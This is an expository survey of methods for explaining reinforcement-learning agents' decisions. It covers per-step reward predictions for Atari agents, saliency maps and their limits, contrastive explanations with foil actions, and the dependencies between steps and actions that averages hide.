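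$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\Big(\sum_j q_j - 3.97\Big)^2 = 2\Big(\sum_j q_j - 3.97\Big)$$

Four adjustable entries that start at zero rise together until each is about 0.99. In a neural network, the last-layer weights for all of an action's outputs receive identical updates, so the outputs still differ only because those weights started at different random values. The entry-by-entry loss prevents this by tying the first entry to the observed reward and each later entry to the one before it.

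### Several steps per output

A longer list needs more outputs, which becomes awkward in tasks that last thousands of steps. Towers and colleagues therefore let each output cover a group of w steps. Thirty outputs of one step each and six outputs of five steps each both cover the next 30 rewards.

Grouping steps can greatly increase how much of the value the list explains. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and γ = 0.99, a list of 40 single steps leaves 67% of the action value in the remainder. A list of 40 five-step groups leaves only 13%.

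Grouping rewards hides their timing within each group. If an agent earns a reward every three steps, the pattern would be clear in single steps but not in groups of five. Training also needs recorded sequences of w steps, because the first entry of the target is the sum of w rewards and the rest comes from the state w steps later. The recorded actions may not match the current policy, as with De Asis and colleagues' blocks of steps. In the experiments, using single steps was important for matching the original agents' action values.

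### Retraining agents that play Atari games

Towers and colleagues started with publicly available DQN agents trained to play Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. They used each agent as the teacher for a new agent, the student, in a procedure called QDagger. The student first trained for 1 million steps on the teacher's stored experience, then for 4 million steps in which it played the game itself. An extra loss term penalised the student for preferring different actions from the teacher. The weight of this term fell as the student's score rose relative to the teacher's.

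| Game | Student's score | Teacher's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 399.0 | 386.9 | +3% |
| Space Invaders | 1444.0 | 1324.0 | +9% |
| Ms Pacman | 2756.0 | 2433.0 | +13% |

These scores come from one training run per game, with a list of 25 single steps. The gains could be due to chance or to the students' additional training, so they are weak evidence that the longer output improves play. The evidence that the longer output does little harm is better. Towers and colleagues tried lists of 5 to 25 steps and groups of up to six steps, with three runs of each setting, and the students approached their teachers' scores in every setting. Retraining took about seven hours on one graphics processor. It ran about 10% slower than ordinary DQN training, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the teacher's network also had to run.

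Longer lists had been expected to need more training. Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, suggests that the first stage of training, on the teacher's experience, kept the separate outputs from diverging. If so, an agent that learns from scratch may have more difficulty.

Towers and colleagues also compared the sum of each student's list with the teacher's action value, and the two became close. But neither this comparison nor the scores test the individual entries. If the entry for step 6 is 0.3 too low and the one for step 9 is 0.3 too high, the sum is still correct and the agent plays just as well. Towers and colleagues did not measure how often rewards arrived at the steps the students predicted, although rollouts from a saved game would make this fairly easy.

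Some of the entries are certainly wrong, since one prediction in the thesis is 1.03 and DQN training limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Towers also notes that the predictions are rather noisy around zero because the agents did not train for long.

### Reading the predicted rewards

For their explanations, Towers and colleagues used students that predicted rewards for 40 single steps. They divided each entry by its discount and drew the expected rewards as a bar chart. The bars peak fairly regularly, every 8 or 9 steps in a Space Invaders scene, about every 15 in Breakout and about every 3 in Ms Pacman. These intervals make sense because an agent can shoot aliens or break bricks only from time to time, while Ms Pacman runs along rows of dots.

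The peaks usually become wider further into the future. In the Space Invaders scene, the first two are at steps 6 and 15, but the third covers steps 23 and 24 and the fourth is spread between steps 30 and 40. A wide peak can mean that a reward is likely but its timing is uncertain. For example, a reward certain to arrive at step 30 or step 31, with equal probability, would appear as two bars of 0.5. Some of this uncertainty comes from chance in the game and from the agent's occasional random actions. Towers and colleagues leave open whether more training would make the peaks sharper.

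In videos of whole games, the peaks move towards the present, which Towers takes as a sign that the agent understands its future rewards. This movement shows that successive predictions agree, but the loss trains them to agree, so it is not independent evidence that they are accurate.

An expected reward can be converted to a probability only if the reward at each step is either zero or one fixed amount. Dividing the expected reward by that amount then gives the probability. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes this possible in games where all rewards are positive whole numbers, because every reward then counts as 1. An entry of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of some reward. In Ms Pacman, the entry doesn't show whether that reward would come from a dot or a much more valuable ghost, since both count the same in training.

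The reading fails if rewards can be both positive and negative. An expected reward of zero could mean that the agent will receive no reward, or that it is equally likely to gain or lose a point. Towers proposes learning a probability distribution for the reward at each step, which would remove this restriction.

Rare rewards can also fall beyond the end of the list. Atari agents usually make 15 decisions per second, so 40 steps cover less than three seconds of play. If the next reward is ten seconds away, every bar should be close to zero and the remainder should hold the whole value. Towers considers extending the list to 100 steps, but expects noise to make the longer charts hard to interpret.

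### Which pixels matter for near and distant rewards

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Towers and colleagues made these maps with Grad-CAM, which calculates how sensitive an output is to the features that an early layer detects in each part of the screen. An ordinary DQN has one output per action, so it gives one map for all future rewards together. A network with a separate output for each future step can give one map for the next reward and another for the reward 40 steps away.

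In one Breakout scene, the ball is prominent in the map for the next step, while the bricks matter more in the map for step 40. Towers and colleagues find this natural, because the ball's position decides what happens next and the remaining bricks affect the longer term. But in a scene from the end of a game, the ball is prominent for step 40 and not for the next step, and they say the reason is unclear.

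Interpretations of this kind have a poor record. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

They then tested some interpretations, using versions of the games in which they could move objects. Breakout agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them, and saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. To test whether this means the agent aims at the tunnel, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored them. If it did, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel, but it changed or faded. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score in different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, while the maps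 stayed much the same. They also found almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly the maps highlighted it, although nearby enemies had seemed to stand out more.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. They did not test Grad-CAM or maps for single time steps, though one of their three methods also relies on the network's sensitivity to its input. Their approach would be a good way to test the claim about near and distant rewards directly on the predictions, without a map. One could remove some bricks from a scene and check whether the prediction for step 40 changes more than the prediction for the next step.

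Later work has combined maps with such tests. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in trained DQN agents, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, two methods that learn a separate policy. Changing the bricks' colour severely damaged the DQN agents' play but barely affected that of the A2C and PPO agents. Similarly sized changes to the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The bricks therefore matter to DQN agents, as the maps suggested, but the experiment doesn't show whether they matter more for distant rewards.

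Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, a more basic difficulty that Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari console in software to calculate sensitivities through a machine whose workings are fully known. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the simplest calculation gives the joystick zero influence on the screen because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which the calculation can't pass through. A smoother treatment of the position gives the right answer. So far, Maier and colleagues have applied this only to the console, not to agents that play on it.

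### Does a retrained copy explain the original?

Towers argues that a student can either replace the teacher or serve as an explainer while the teacher continues to act, because the two have similar scores and action values. The first use is straightforward, since the same agent then makes both the predictions and the decisions. The second requires the student to have the same future as the teacher, which similar scores do not guarantee.

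Small differences in behaviour add up over a long list, as they do with a log from another policy. Even if student and teacher chose the same action in 99% of states, they would agree throughout a 40-step stretch only about 67% of the time. Some disagreements would hardly matter, such as firing one step later, but others could lead to a different part of the maze. Towers doesn't report how often the two agree, but the student's higher score in Ms Pacman suggests they may play somewhat differently.

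Agents can also reach similar scores by relying on different parts of the image. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiments, PPO and a variant of DQN called QR-DQN both scored about 400, but the bricks were about three times as important to QR-DQN. Agents trained by the same method resembled each other more closely, so a student and teacher that are both DQNs are more likely to rely on similar pixels. Still, a map of what the student relies on does not prove that the teacher relies on the same pixels. Maier and colleagues raise a similar objection to XDQN, a method that trains a more transparent model to imitate a DQN. They argue that the strongest evidence for the model's correctness is its agreement with a network whose workings remain unknown.

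The predictions would follow the teacher if the target used the action that the teacher would take in the next state, instead of the student's best action there. The result would be much like the explainer of Ruggeri and colleagues, with a remainder added. Like any separately learned sequence, the predictions might not add up to the teacher's own action value.

### Turning the numbers into sentences

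A bar chart of expected rewards means little to someone who has never studied reinforcement learning, so Towers gave the numbers, rounded to two decimal places, to the language model GPT-4o and asked for a one-sentence summary. Towers instructed the model to describe how far away the rewards were and whether they formed a regular pattern, and to ignore values near zero as noise. The prompt also included two short example lists with their summaries. The model's answers had little to do with the task without these examples and were too long without the one-sentence limit.

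Towers compared three versions of the instructions. The first contained no information about the game. The second explained what earns a reward and that an expected reward should be read as a probability, so that the model would describe 0.84 as an 84% chance of 1 point rather than as a reward of 0.84. The third also included a picture of the screen. The extra information made the summaries easier to understand. For one Space Invaders scene, the summary from the first version gave a peak reward of 0.8, while the summary from the second described the agent as highly confident of shooting an alien.

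Towers judged the summaries to be of high quality and went on to test them with 100 people. But the published samples contain errors that a reader without the chart could not detect:

- In a Breakout scene, the highest expected reward was 0.27. The summary said that the agent was likely to break a brick, with high confidence, although the chance at that step was only about one in four.
- For the Space Invaders peak of 0.8, the three versions placed the reward two steps away, three steps away and at the next step.
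- In a Ms Pacman scene, the first version described rewards roughly every 6 or 7 steps. The second listed nine dots between steps 2 and 34, which is one every 4 steps on average.

The instruction to ignore small values can also remove important information. In the Space Invaders example, the later entries were around 0.02 or 0.03. Over more than 35 steps, these add up to about 0.9 expected rewards, slightly more than the peak. They may be noise, or they may mean that the agent will probably hit another alien at a time it can't predict. The first version mentioned these values, but the two versions with more knowledge of the game left them out.

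Towers preferred a language model to fixed sentence templates because it can adapt to new games without further programming. A template, however, would count the steps the same way every time and would call a 27% chance likely only if someone had written that rule. A system could also combine the two, using a program to find the peaks and their probabilities and a language model only to word the explanation.

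## Why this action rather than another?

Someone who asks why the drone went down usually has an alternative in mind, such as going up or staying where it was. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a barn that catches fire. Oxygen helped cause the fire, but it doesn't explain why this barn burned and the nearby buildings did not, since they contained oxygen too. A lit cigarette thrown into the hay would explain the difference.

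The right answer therefore depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with. The drone moves down rather than up because both paths hold four points, but it collects them sooner by going down. It moves down rather than staying put because staying put earns nothing, regardless of timing.

### Subtracting one sequence from another

Ruggeri and colleagues suggest explaining a choice by comparing the outcome sequences of the fact and the foil, for instance by subtracting one from the other. For a chosen action a₁ and a foil a₂, the difference at step h is

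$$\Delta_h = O_h(s,a_1) - O_h(s,a_2)$$

Adding up the discounted differences so far gives a *running difference*:

$$D_h = \sum_{i=0}^{h} \gamma^i \Delta_i$$

If the outcome is the reward and the sum covers the whole future, the running difference ends at Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂), the gap between the two action values. On the way there, it shows when each action is ahead. For the drone, it develops like this:

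| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for down minus reward for up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Running difference at γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 2.71 | 0.27 |
| Running difference at γ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

By step 3, the drone has collected three coins on the lower path and nothing on the upper one, so the lower path leads by 2.71 points after discounting. The chest then cuts this lead to 0.27. (Subtracting the rounded values, 3.52 and 3.26, gives 0.26.) Without discounting, the running difference ends at zero.

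The comparison can favour the wrong path if the prediction horizon is too short. If the chest held 5 points, the running difference would still be 2.71 at step 3, but it would end at −0.55 and the drone would go up. An explanation that stopped at step 3 would make the other path look better. Both sequences leave out the value beyond the horizon, so the largest possible error in their difference is twice that of a single sequence.

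### Only the first action changes

In both sequences, the agent follows its own policy after the first action. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) makes this explicit for its own method, in which every later action comes from the same fixed policy. The foil "up" therefore means going up once and then doing whatever the agent would do from there.

This comparison may not be the one the user meant. Suppose a taxi could go east to reach a shortcut that its policy has never learned to use. After one move east, the policy would turn the taxi around, so the foil's sequence would look like the original trip with two wasted moves. The comparison shows the outcome of going east if this agent keeps driving, and that outcome may be much worse than a good driver would achieve.

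Ruggeri and colleagues compare two first moves, south and east, for a taxi with limited fuel. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up its passenger and 20 for the delivery, and loses 1 point per move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses fuel. The policy chooses south, after which the taxi will most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and deliver them at step 7 without refuelling. If the taxi goes east instead, the policy makes it refuel first.

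Going south looks reckless because the taxi has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The taxi apparently has no fuel to spare, since the trip takes six moves, not counting the pickup and delivery, and the chance that traffic blocks at least one move is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

The running difference shows why the policy accepts this risk. South is ahead from step 2. Its lead jumps at step 5, when the taxi may run out of fuel on the eastern trip, and falls back one step later, when it may run out on the southern trip. The two risks are about equal, so their effects nearly cancel. South ends up ahead because the eastern trip is longer and loses more reward to moves and refuelling. South's lead is clear by step 29.

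A chart of only the difference would hide the danger, because two risks of about 50% barely differ. Anyone deciding whether to let the taxi set off at all needs to see both sequences, which Ruggeri and colleagues show next to the difference.

Predictions for foils can also be less reliable. For five of the six events in the taxi experiment, the largest error was greater for actions the policy would not choose than for actions it would. For running out of fuel, the largest errors were 0.34 and 0.17 respectively. With a penalty of 100 points, an error of 0.34 shifts the expected return by 34 points, which is more than the taxi earns for a pickup and a delivery together. Average errors were similar for both kinds of action.

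### When the reward is only delayed

Towers and colleagues study an agent that plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots at its enemies. They compute the difference between the future rewards predicted if the agent fires and those predicted if it does nothing. The difference spikes in favour of firing, then in favour of doing nothing, and then stays near zero. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later and get the same reward after a short delay.

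Suppose a hit is worth 1 point and comes at step 5 if the agent fires and at step 6 if it waits. At γ = 0.99, the running difference in discounted reward rises to 0.95 at step 5 and drops to about 0.01 at step 6. Someone who saw only the two action values would find them almost equal and couldn't tell whether the shot was pointless or just not urgent.

The result also depends on the policy taking over after one step. The agent might land several fewer hits if it held fire for the next two seconds, but the comparison doesn't test that. It also doesn't rule out a lasting effect from the choice, since the predictions cover only 40 steps.

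Other choices affect the expected rewards for longer, and the sequences for the two actions converge only slowly. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river and shoots at targets, one of the expected rewards is 0.8 if the player moves left and 0.2 if the player moves right. In Ms Pacman, moving away from the dots limits the expected rewards to about 0.5.

### Different routes with similar values

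Yau and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with belief maps. They scale the maps for the best and second-best actions to between 0 and 1 and split them into three pictures. Two show the visits the agent expects more often after one action than after the other. The third shows the visits common to both, calculated as the smaller of the two entries for each state and action. Scaling makes the pictures easier to read, but their differences no longer add up to the gap in value.

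Yau and colleagues consider the two taxi routes, with values of 7.71 and 7.08, equally good. If so, the gap of 0.64 is an error in the agent's estimates, not a reason to prefer the first route. In another state of the taxi game, the values are −2.37 for north and −5.20 for east. The maps show that going east would leave the taxi stuck, so a user can see that this gap reflects a real problem. Neither contrast shows when anything would happen.

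### Giving both actions the same luck

Rollouts can estimate these differences too, though with a standard error of 0.07 for two events of probability 0.5 and 100 separate rollouts per action. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by simulating both actions with the same random events, so that, for example, the same gusts hit the drone whichever way it goes. Much of the luck then cancels. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to

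$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1-0.9)}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

Reaching this precision with separate runs would take ten times as many runs. Chen and colleagues also use the same later actions in both runs, which works because the policy in their experiments acts at random. A policy that reacts to its surroundings will choose different actions after different first moves, so the two runs can share only the random events. The technique also requires a simulator that can repeat those events.

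They then trained a network to predict only how the discounted outcomes of each action differ from the average over all actions. In simulated control tasks with many added signals that the agent could not influence, this network ranked actions better than networks of the same size that predicted complete futures. The drawback for explanation is that the network never learns what the actions have in common, which for the taxi would include most of the risk of running out of fuel.

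### A whole plan as the foil

People often ask about more than one move. For a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, van der Waa and colleagues give the example of asking why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. An explainer trained on the agent's policy can't supply the outcome sequence for the second plan, because it only predicts what happens when the agent takes one action and then follows its policy.

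Van der Waa and colleagues turn the question into a *foil policy*. They add a second set of action values, Q_I, to the agent's own:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Q_I favours the actions in the user's plan, and the foil policy chooses its actions from Q_f in the same way as the agent chooses from Q. The agent learns Q_I in simulation from an artificial reward for following the plan:

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\; e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_0)/\sigma\right)^2}\,\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big]\,(1+\epsilon)$$

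Here s₀ is the current state, s_i is the state after i simulated steps, d is the distance between them, a_f is the action in the user's plan and a_t is the agent's own choice. Four settings control the result:

- σ sets how far the plan extends. The exponential weight is 1 in the current state, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
- ε sets how strongly the foil policy prefers the plan to the agent's own choice.
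- γ_f is the discount factor for Q_I. With a low value, the foil policy should follow the plan at every step. With a high value, it may depart from the plan if this creates more chances to follow it later.
- n is the number of simulated steps. It should be at least 3σ, where the weight is nearly zero.

The added reward should be just large enough to make the agent choose the plan's action, but the formula doesn't always achieve this. It compares immediate rewards, and the drone's first move earns nothing in either direction, so the added reward for going up would be zero and the drone would still go down. If the agent's own action earned more immediately, the formula would penalize the plan's action. Setting γ_f to 0 should force the agent to follow the plan, but it makes the added reward zero. Basing the added reward on the gap in action values would be safer. For the drone, a bonus of 0.29,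 slightly more than the gap of 0.27, would raise the value of going up from 3.26 to 3.55, just above the 3.52 for going down.

Van der Waa and colleagues prefer added values to forcing the agent to carry out the plan, because added values let the agent depart from it when something else is worth more in the long run. This makes the foil a more sensible alternative, but it may no longer be the plan the user asked about.

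The explanation lists the situations and outcomes that occur on the agent's simulated path but not on the foil's. A longer version also lists those that occur only on the foil's path. These lists ignore timing, so they would show no difference in the Seaquest example, where both paths contain one hit. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of a single action, although van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

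### Foils in everyday language

Users may describe a foil loosely, by asking for instance why an agent isn't more cautious. In Kim and colleagues' system for the four water tanks, a language model translates such a request into a number α, which changes the agent's sequence of pump voltages:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose the agent raises a voltage from 4 to 6 and keeps it there. A cautious version with α = 0.3 would raise it to 4.6, then 5.02, then 5.31. An aggressive version with α = 1.5 would overshoot to 7, fall to 5.5 and then rise to 6.25. A separate formula produces the opposite behaviour, which here would lower the voltage to 2.

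The user can also ask about a fixed voltage or a different controller, such as one that only switches between two voltages. If the user asks for a different controller, one language model writes its code and another checks that the code matches the request. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the alternative runs for 200 seconds, or ten steps, before the agent takes over again.

One of these comparisons explains an inverse response in one of the lower tanks. Doing the opposite of what the agent did reduced it immediately, but worsened the inverse response in the other lower tank, and control deteriorated overall. An operator who watched only the first tank and wanted to intervene would learn why the agent hadn't taken the opposite action.

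### Foils that a program finds

Some newer methods search for a foil automatically. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a recorded run and looks for the policy that changes the fewest actions while still reaching a chosen expected total reward, even under the least favourable model of the environment that the method allows. An engineer can use the result to see how few actions would have had to change.

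*Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares a complete run with others that depart from it. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the paper's new measure selected a run that was shorter than all of its alternatives. A run selected by gaps in action values was longer than several of its alternatives, and the paper treats such an explanation as confusing or incorrect. But a developer may learn more from a shorter alternative, because it reveals a choice that the agent could improve.

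Another kind of contrast keeps the agent's policy fixed and looks for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested four methods of doing this on an agent that moves bicycles between five simulated docking stations. Each method found an alternative state for 99 of 100 decisions. For one method, 18% of the alternatives were implausible, for example because a station held more bicycles than it had room for. The other three always gave plausible alternatives but took between 35 and 191 seconds to find each one. These explanations show how the state would have to differ for the agent to choose another action, but not what would happen after either action.

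Some questions are about a habit, so there is no single decision to contrast with an alternative. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, and only its frequency is strange. They propose measuring such a habit with one number computed from the policy, then asking why that number is high. They have not yet built a method that answers this question.

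### Are contrasts easier to understand?

Contrastive explanations seem natural because people explain things to each other this way. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether they work better than complete ones for policies. Participants saw a maze and a decision tree that described how an agent moves through it, and had to predict the agent's move from a marked cell. A complete tree gave an action for every cell. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent differed from a player called Alice, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice. Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way.

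Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10. Each participant used both kinds of explanation in all four combinations of size:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Easier, in participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
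| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

Contrastive trees never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly either. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. Participants did remember the rule, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits because they failed the practice questions, so the results may not apply to people who find decision trees difficult.

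The study is a good reason not to assume that a contrast always helps, but it didn't test a comparison of outcome sequences. Its trees described what the agent does throughout the maze, not what would follow from an action. Participants had to combine the contrastive tree with a rule they remembered, whereas a chart can show both futures side by side, as a later study did with videos. Predicting an agent's next move also doesn't require knowing why it rejected another move.

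Size may also matter more for outcome sequences, because six events over 30 steps give 180 numbers for each action, far more than the number of end points in the largest tree. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrasts to become more useful when complete explanations are too large to understand. Their result is still a reason not to show the difference alone, because a user would have to remember or guess the outcomes it was measured against.

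In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) found more support for contrasts. These agents follow plans that programmers have written in terms of beliefs and goals, rather than learning by reinforcement. A contrastive answer leaves out every reason that applies equally to the fact and the foil, which in one example reduced six reasons to two. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. But people who received no explanation trusted the systems about as much as either group, and trust doesn't show that people understood the agent.

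People preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios, the full answer in two others, and neither in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full answer, the contrastive answer explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suggests that participants had not expected the robot to toss it, and the answer did not mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Similarly, *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations improved people's decisions, especially when they addressed a likely misconception.

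The simplest way to get the right foil is to ask the user. If the user doesn't name one, Winikoff's program includes every reason that would count against at least one possible foil, which makes the answer longer. With outcome sequences, the same approach would require a comparison with every other available action. For an agent with nine actions, the explanation would need eight comparisons, most of them with actions the user had never considered.

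## What do expected outcomes at each step hide?

Each entry in an outcome sequence is an average over all the runs that could follow an action. Even if every entry is exact, the sequence doesn't show how outcomes at different steps are related within a single run. It also depends on how the designer wrote the reward and which outcomes someone chose to track. Value functions have much the same limits, although rewriting the reward affects them less.

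### Links between steps

Suppose a drone passes two charging points on its way home. Under an all-or-nothing policy, it gets a charge at both points on half of its runs and at neither on the other half. Under an either-or policy, it always gets exactly one charge, and each point is equally likely to supply it. If each charge counts as 1 point of reward, the two policies compare as follows:

| | All-or-nothing policy | Either-or policy |
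|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at each step | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Action value at γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible rewards at each step | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Possible totals | 0 or 2, equally likely | always 1 |
| Possible runs | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

If the drone needs one charge to get home, the all-or-nothing policy strands it on half of its trips and the either-or policy never does. Neither the outcome sequence nor the action value shows this difference. Discounting doesn't reveal it either, because it changes both values by the same amount.

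Predicting the full distribution of rewards at each step, as Salomonsson does, would expose a treasure chest that is missing on half of the runs. It would not separate these two policies, since each step gives 0 or 1 with equal probability under both. The missing information is the covariance, which measures whether two rewards tend to come together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_0 + r_1) = \mathrm{Var}(r_0) + \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_0, r_1)$$

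Both variances on the right are 0.25 for either policy. The covariance is 0.25 for the all-or-nothing policy and −0.25 for the either-or policy, so the variance of the total is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A sequence of 30 steps has 435 such covariances, too many to show on a chart.

Distributional reinforcement learning, the approach of Bellemare and colleagues, predicts the distribution of the total reward. This separates the two policies but doesn't show when rewards arrive. Even the distribution of the total and the distribution at each step together may not be enough to tell policies apart. Suppose one policy earns a point at each of steps 0 and 1 or only at step 2, and another earns a point at each of steps 0 and 2 or only at step 1, with equal probability. Under both policies, each step has a one-half chance of a point, and the undiscounted total is equally likely to be 1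 or 2. But a point at step 0 is followed by one at step 1 under the first policy and at step 2 under the second.

Capturing every dependence between rewards at different steps requires the joint distribution of all the rewards. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides practical algorithms, with convergence guarantees, for learning the joint distribution of several returns, such as one for each type of reward. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) also replaces the discount factor with a matrix that can mix these returns. In principle, such a matrix could shift each component one place along at every step, much as Towers and colleagues do with their list of predicted rewards. Each sample from the learned distribution would then be a possible reward sequence for a single run.

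A simulator makes it much easier to show a few complete rollouts next to the averages. Four or five runs of the all-or-nothing policy would probably make its pattern obvious, though rare combinations of outcomes would still be missing.

### Keeping different behaviours apart

Averages can also blend distinct plans. In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that walks to a fork in a maze, then turns right with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/3, or goes back with probability 1/6. A map of its average future visits covers all three directions, but the same map could describe an agent that spends some time in each direction on every run. Belief maps can blend distinct plans in the same way.

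Wiltzer and colleagues instead learn a distribution over maps. For the maze, this distribution contains one map for each behaviour, each with its probability. A user can choose a reward afterwards and use the maps to calculate the distribution of total reward. If turning right is worth 6 points and everything else is worth nothing, the average map gives a value of 3, while the separate maps give 6 or 0 with equal probability. The reward must depend only on the state, with no randomness of its own. Each map still adds up visits over time, so it does not give their order.

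A user may also want to know why an outcome is uncertain. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the variance of the return among features of the current state. The agent learns from boards with randomly hidden squares, so it can estimate how much each square reduces the uncertainty. In one game of noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a weak move by the opponent reduced uncertainty about the rest of the game the most.

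The rank correlations with exact Shapley values were between 0.69 and 0.85 in noughts and crosses and 4 × 4 Minesweeper for uncertainty that remains even when the agent sees the whole board. The method explains the spread of the total, but not when the risk arises. It also doesn't cover uncertainty due to too little training, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

### Links between actions

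Expected rewards, and even full reward distributions, also hide how the outcomes of two actions are related. *Joint MDPs and Reinforcement Learning in Coupled-Dynamics Environments* (Kaya, Ghasemi and Hashemi, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. Suppose one action earns 1 point on heads and another earns 1 point on tails. Each earns the point half of the time, so their reward distributions are identical, but on every toss exactly one of them earns it. If both actions earned the point on heads, each action's distribution would be the same as before, but the choice between them would never matter.

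Subtracting one outcome sequence from the other gives zero in both cases, and so does subtracting the action values. Neither difference shows a user how often the rejected action would have turned out better. Kaya and colleagues develop a method for learning the variances and covariances of returns across actions. It needs a simulator that can simulate the results of several actions under the same random events, as Chen and colleagues' paired simulations do.

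### Events that can happen more than once

If a water tank has a 10% chance of overflowing at each of ten steps, the expected number of overflows is 1. The probability of at least one depends on how the overflows are linked:

| How the overflows occur | Expected number | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one on every run, at a random step | 1 | 100% |
| Independently at each step | 1 | 65% |
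| At every step on 10% of runs, otherwise never | 1 | 10% |

All three cases have the same outcome sequence. In general, the probability that an event ever happens lies between the largest entry in the sequence and the sum of its entries, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The bounds are equal in simple cases, such as when the event can happen at only one step. A general value function that counts overflows without discounting can't distinguish the three cases either, because it equals 1 in each, and it doesn't include the individual entries needed for the lower bound.

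An explainer can predict the probability of at least one overflow directly if it stops counting after the first. Let P_h be the probability that the event happens within h steps. After a step to state s′, with o equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise, the training target is

$$o + (1-o)\sum_b \pi(b|s')\,P_{h-1}(s',b)$$

If the tank has just overflowed, the target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the probability of an overflow within the remaining h − 1 steps. Subtracting the probability of an overflow within h − 1 steps from the probability within h steps gives the probability that the first overflow happens at step h. A value function can use the same rule, so this limit comes from the choice of outcome and is fairly easy to fix.

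Other questions concern the order of events. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines two types of event that cover many of them. An "eventually" event happens if a condition holds at some point in a run. An "until" event happens if one condition holds until another becomes true. A program called a model checker can calculate the probability of either event from a model of the environment and a fixed policy.

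*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this to an agent that orders platelets for a simulated blood bank. Platelets last only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few may leave patients without any. Under the trained policy, the stock had a 2.9% chance of running out at least once in 200 steps (100 days), and a 1.5% chance of running out without first falling below five units. About half of the shortages would therefore come without a warning period in which staff could intervene. Separate probabilities of low stock and of a shortage at each step could not show this, because they don't show whether low stock came before the shortage in the same run.

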